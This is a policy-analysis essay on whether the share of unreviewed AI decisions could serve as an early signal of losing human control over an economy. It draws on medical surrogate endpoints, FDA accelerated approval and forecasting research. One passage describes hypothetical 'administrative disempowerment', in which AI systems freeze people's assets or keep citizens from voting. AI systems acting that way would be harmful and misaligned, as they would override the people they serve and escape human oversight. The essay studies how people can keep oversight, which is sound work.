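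| Clusters | 95% interval if the observed correlation is 0.8 | Observed correlation needed for a lower limit of 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 to 0.95 | 0.96 |
| 40 | 0.65 to 0.89 | 0.92 |
| 170 | 0.74 to 0.85 | 0.89 |

If the observed correlation were 0.8, ten clusters could not distinguish a poor signal from an excellent one. Forty would rule out a poor one, but the lower confidence limit would still be well below the 0.85 that IQWiG requires for cancer surrogates. Adding more clusters could not raise it to 0.85, because the lower limit is always below the observed correlation. If the true correlation were 0.9, the study would need about 170 companies to have an 80% chance of meeting the requirement.

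These intervals assume that researchers know each company's effects exactly, whereas a real study would estimate them from a limited number of teams. Random error in the drill scores weakens the observed correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(true variance / (true variance + error variance))

Suppose the true effects on the drill score have a standard deviation of 10 points across companies, and the scores of teams that follow the same rule have a standard deviation of 15. With 10 teams in each half of a company, the error variance of each company's estimated effect is 15² × 2/10 = 45. A true correlation of 0.9 would appear as 0.9 × √(100/145), or about 0.75, even if the logs measured the effect on the signal without error. With 40 teams in each half, it would appear as 0.85. The bivariate models that Bujkiewicz and colleagues recommend correct this bias, but the corrected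 interval would be wider than the one in the table.

A first study of this size would almost certainly fail the strictest medical standard, but it could still produce useful predictions with intervals that reflect their uncertainty. NICE's advisers prefer such predictions to a cut-off. Bujkiewicz and colleagues also list value-of-information analysis among their methods. It compares the cost of further research with the gain from better decisions, and could help a government decide whether to pay to study the other 130 companies.

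### Using the signal as an alarm

Forecasting requires less, because the signal only has to identify companies at risk. Suppose a supervisor raises an alarm whenever a company's share of unreviewed decisions passes a set level. The alarm's sensitivity is the share of companies that trigger it among those that later fail a drill, and its specificity is the share that don't trigger it among those that pass.

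Take 1,000 companies, of which 5% would fail, and an alarm with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity:

| | Would fail the drill | Would pass the drill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alarm | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 alarms are true, or about 30%. Most are false because there are 19 times as many sound companies as failing ones, so false alarms from just 10% of the sound companies outnumber the true alarms. The share of true alarms would be 67% if 20% of companies would fail, and about 7% if only 1% would.

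An alarm that is wrong 70% of the time can still be useful. It raises a company's estimated risk of failure from 5% to 30%, and the absence of an alarm lowers it to about 1%. If every alarm leads to an inspection, and inspections reliably prevent failures, then 135 inspections prevent 40 failures, so the scheme is worthwhile if preventing one failure is worth more than 3.4 inspections. That is probably true of inspections, but it might not be true if the response to each alarm were an order to stop using AI.

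The study of 40 companies could not establish these accuracy figures, because at a base rate of 5% only about two of the companies would fail. Even a study of 1,000 companies, with 50 failures, would only place the sensitivity somewhere between 67% and 89%. An economy-wide loss of control has no base rate, so nobody can calculate what share of alarms would be true.

### Asking forecasters instead

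Where there are no outcomes to count, researchers can ask people what they expect. The most relevant attempt is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), which aimed to find early events that would change informed people's minds about the risk from AI. Its outcome was human extinction caused by AI by 2100, defined as a fall in the world's population below 5,000. This is much narrower than loss of human control over an economy.

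The research team first interviewed 21 experts and three "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, for about an hour each. Each person estimated the probability of extinction, then named events along the way that would raise or lower it, usually at three dates. For each event, they gave a new probability of extinction, assuming the event had happened. These answers form a conditional tree, a simple diagram of events and the factor by which each one changes the final probability. The team turned the suggested events into 75 questions with precise rules for deciding the answer.

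Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their forecast. McCaslin and colleagues combined the two estimates into a "value of information", which is how much someone expects to learn from finding out whether the event happens. A simple version is the average size of the change in the forecast. Suppose a forecaster puts the outcome at 2%, and thinks there is a 10% chance of an event that would raise this to 11%. If the event does not happen, her forecast falls to 1%. The average change is 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8 percentage points. An event that would raise her forecast to 50%, but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening, gives an average change of about 0.1 points.

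By this kind of measure, the new questions about events before 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms (p = 0.025). The comparison was not very demanding, because the platforms choose questions to interest people, not to be informative about extinction. One of the best new questions was whether "administrative disempowerment" will occur by 2030, meaning that AI systems in some country do any of several things on a large scale, such as freezing assets that affect at least 1% of the population for over a year, or keeping at least 5% of voting-age citizens out of a national election. Superforecasters expected the answer to resolve 3.55% of their uncertainty about extinction, compared with 0.28% for the best question from the platforms.

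This is probably the closest any forecasting study has come to a signal of lost control, but a country where AI systems kept one voter in twenty from voting would already have lost a good deal of control. The event is more like an intermediate endpoint than a leading indicator, and a supervisor would want a warning years before it happened.

McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge their study's limits. Eight people answered most of the questions, spending no more than a minute on each. The experts came through the researchers' and funders' networks, and 13 of the 21 put the risk of extinction above 10%. The superforecasters, who were relatively sceptical, found questions about concrete harms the most useful, whereas the experts also valued questions about whether developers had succeeded in aligning AI with human goals. The choice of signal may therefore depend on whom researchers ask.

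Even if all of them had agreed, that would not have validated the signal. The value of information measures what forecasters believe about the link between an event and an outcome, so it can't show whether a belief they share is correct. Heart doctors before CAST would probably have given extra heartbeats a high value of information. McCaslin and colleagues also did not ask whether the events would cause the outcome or merely accompany it. A forecaster could reasonably treat an event as a bad sign without believing that banning it would make anyone safer.

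They plan to follow up from 2030, when the first questions resolve, to see whether forecasters change their minds as much as they expected to. That would test whether people can predict their own reactions. To test whether the reactions are justified, researchers would need an outcome that arrives sooner than 2100, such as the drill results. Forecasters could predict each company's drill score from its signal before the results came in, and researchers could then check the predictions. Forecasters who did well would deserve more trust on questions that nobody can check yet, though predicting an eight-week drill well is only modest evidence that someone can predict what will happen to an economy.

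### Validated and "reasonably likely" surrogates

Medicine also has to make decisions before validation is complete. In the 1980s Robert Temple, then at the FDA, distinguished "validated" surrogates, which could support full approval of a drug, from "reasonably likely" ones, which could support provisional use. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank that wants more investment in good surrogates, describes in *Proxy Praxis* (2025) how this distinction became the basis of accelerated approval. The FDA introduced accelerated approval in 1992, during the AIDS epidemic.

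A validated surrogate should have evidence from many trials that it predicts the outcome, as blood pressure does for stroke. A reasonably likely surrogate has strong evidence from mechanism or from patients, but lacks that evidence from many trials. The FDA can use it to approve a drug for a serious disease on condition that the manufacturer runs a further trial to confirm the benefit. The Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope* explains that the FDA can withdraw the approval if the manufacturer doesn't.

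The boundary is less clear in practice. *Proxy Praxis* cites a 2024 review of 37 markers used in trials for chronic diseases other than cancer. For 22 of them, the reviewers found no published meta-analysis linking effects on the marker to effects on patients, and only three of the other 15 had consistently strong results. The FDA publishes a table of more than 200 surrogates that it has accepted or would accept, but does not grade the evidence for each. The Federation of American Scientists argues that drug companies treat a listing in this table as approval of the marker. A government that published a list of delegation signals could avoid this by printing the evidence, or the lack of it, beside each signal.

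### How often confirmation arrives

Several groups have counted what happened to drugs after accelerated approval. Friends of Cancer Research's *30+ Years of Accelerated Approval*, by an advocacy group that supports the programme, covers approvals up to the end of 2024. Ronnebaum, in *Trends and Postmarketing Outcomes of Accelerated Approvals*, continues to the end of 2025 but leaves out vaccines, blood products, and gene and cell therapies. AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024), from the American Association for Cancer Research, describes a study of cancer drugs that had at least five years to complete their trials. AJMC's *Concerns Persist Over Reliance on Surrogate End Points in FDA Accelerated Approvals* (2025) reports on drugs and vaccines for other diseases. All four count each use of a drug separately or nearly so:

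| Source | Approvals covered | Converted to full approval | Still waiting | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends of Cancer Research | 344 from 1992 to 2024 | 54% | 32% | 13% |
| Ronnebaum | 1992 to 2025, with exclusions | 60% | 26% | 14% |
| AACR | 46 for cancer, from 2013 to 2017 | 63% (the remainder) | 15% | 22% |
| AJMC | 50 outside cancer, from 2013 to 2024 | 38% | 56% | 6% |

According to Friends of Cancer Research's figures, 189 of the 234 approvals with a final decision (about 81%) became full approvals. This may overstate the success rate of reasonably likely surrogates, because the undecided cases could turn out worse. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* examined 102 cancer approvals that the FDA eventually converted and found that drugs with low benefit or safety concerns took longer to convert. But 79% of the undecided cases that Friends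 of Cancer Research counted were no more than five years old, so many may be on schedule.

Conversion can also happen without anyone measuring the true endpoint. Of the 19 conversions outside cancer, 10 again relied on surrogates, and seven of those 10 used the same endpoint as the original approval. The equivalent for a delegation signal would be to measure the share of unreviewed decisions a second time and treat the result as confirmation that a law had restored human control.

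Accelerated approval worked as designed in a recent withdrawal. *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer* (Attobrah, 2026) reports that on 30 September 2026 the FDA withdrew the drug's accelerated approval for patients whose lung cancer had spread and had grown during or after platinum-based chemotherapy, after the confirmatory trial, LAGOON, failed to show that patients lived longer. The FDA could remove this use without rejecting the drug for every other, and Zepzelca keeps a separate approval, in combination with another drug, as maintenance treatment for extensive small cell lung cancer.

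Aduhelm, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, is a warning about how loosely regulators can interpret "reasonably likely". The FDA gave it accelerated approval in June 2021 because it cleared amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. According to *Proxy Praxis*, several large trials had already shown that clearing amyloid did not reliably slow the disease. Evidence for a provisional surrogate is normally incomplete, but in this case the FDA approved the drug despite evidence against the marker. Three of the FDA's outside advisers resigned in protest. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, then restricted payment for drugs of this kind, in Aduhelm's case to patients in approved trials. Aduhelm was withdrawn in November 2024, according to FDA's *CDER Drug and Biologic Accelerated Approvals Based on a Surrogate Endpoint* (2025).

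Late trials are a more common problem. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* notes that nearly half of the uses that received accelerated approval between 1992 and 2020 had no completed confirmatory trial. *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) reports that many of the studies the FDA requires after approval, for both drugs and devices, are behind schedule or overdue. This is partly because patients who can already get a drug from their doctor have little reason to join a trial and risk getting a placebo. Recent guidance therefore recommends that the confirmatory trial be under way before approval.

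The same advice would apply even more strongly to delegation. Once AI systems that close decisions become standard, few companies will want to make half their teams wait 18 months for them. Companies will also have a reason to game the signal once a regulator judges them by it, so researchers should start the study while the signal still has no consequences.

### What a provisional signal could justify

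The medical standard for accelerated approval does not transfer directly, because regulators use it to permit a drug on weak evidence, while a government worried about loss of control would be restricting a technology on weak evidence. If the evidence turns out to be wrong, the government has delayed a useful technology, whereas the drug regulator has exposed patients to a useless drug.

The strength of the evidence should limit how costly the response may be. One possible ordering, which is a judgement and not a finding, runs as follows:

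| Precaution | Cost if the signal is wrong | Could a provisional signal justify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Companies report their share of unreviewed decisions | Some staff time | Yes |
| Companies with a high share run restoration drills | Several weeks of slower work | Yes |
| Critical services keep enough trained people to operate without AI | Wages for people whose work AI systems could do | Yes, with a date for review |
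| A person must take part in certain decisions that nobody can reverse | Slower decisions, and worse ones where the AI system is more accurate | In high-stakes fields, for a limited time |
| A permanent ban on delegation throughout a sector | Most of the benefits of delegation | No |

Moon and Boudreaux support several of the middle rows for other reasons. They write that restoring human decision-making would require organisations to maintain expertise, institutional knowledge and the ability to deliberate together. They also name democratic government, military uses and critical infrastructure as fields that may need a minimum of human participation. A rule requiring participation would also need drills and planted errors, because signatures alone may not prevent any more mistakes.

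Waiting for better evidence also risks a loss. To use invented figures, suppose validation takes three years, and keeping trained people in a critical service costs 2 units a year, or 6 in total. If the signal is sound, keeping them prevents a loss of 40. Acting now is then better if the signal has more than a 6/40, or 15%, chance of being sound. A ban that prevented the same loss but cost 12 units a year would need a chance of more than 90%. A cheap precaution can therefore be reasonable on evidence far too weak to support a ban.

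This arithmetic becomes dangerous when the possible loss is enormous. If losing control of the economy counts as a loss of a million units, a one-in-ten-thousand chance that the signal is sound would justify the ban, and so would a one-in-ten-thousand chance that almost any other signal is sound. Nobody can estimate such small probabilities well enough to rely on them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that people dispute the structure of catastrophic AI scenarios and the values of their main parameters, which makes it hard to use analyses of these scenarios to set thresholds.

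A minimum standard of evidence would provide a stopping point. For a delegation signal to count as "reasonably likely", a regulator could require a specific mechanism, an association with drill results across organisations, and no good study with contrary findings. No signal meets this standard today, because nobody has published such an association. The remaining options would be reporting and drills, which a government could justify as ways of collecting evidence whether or not the signal is right.

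The standard for removing a safeguard should be higher. If a government cancelled the drills and let companies dismiss their remaining specialists because the share of unreviewed decisions fell after a new law, it would be treating a provisional signal as a validated surrogate, and a mistake might be hard to reverse. Weir and Taylor cite a comparison of 185 trials in which treatment effects measured on surrogates were on average 28% to 48% larger than effects measured on final outcomes. A law judged by a convenient signal may similarly look better than it is.

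Demanding too much proof can also be harmful. The FDA qualified bone density as a surrogate for osteoporosis trials in December 2025, after an effort that began in 2013, even though researchers already had decades of trial data. *Proxy Praxis* contrasts this with older surrogates that remain in use without serious checks. A delegation signal has no comparable data, so a government that insisted on full validation before acting might wait until delegation was nearly complete.

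Provisional measures therefore need an expiry date and somebody with a reason to finish the study. AI companies would gain from delay if a restriction lapsed automatically whenever the evidence was late, but the regulator would have little reason to hurry if it continued automatically. The Federation of American Scientists points out that drug manufacturers have no incentive to show that their own surrogates fail, and wants public research agencies to test the surrogates and regulators to drop those that fail. For delegation, a government could give the study to an independent body with its own budget and access to company logs. It could also introduce the drills at a randomly chosen half of the eligible companies first, so that the other half would serve as a comparison group from the first day.
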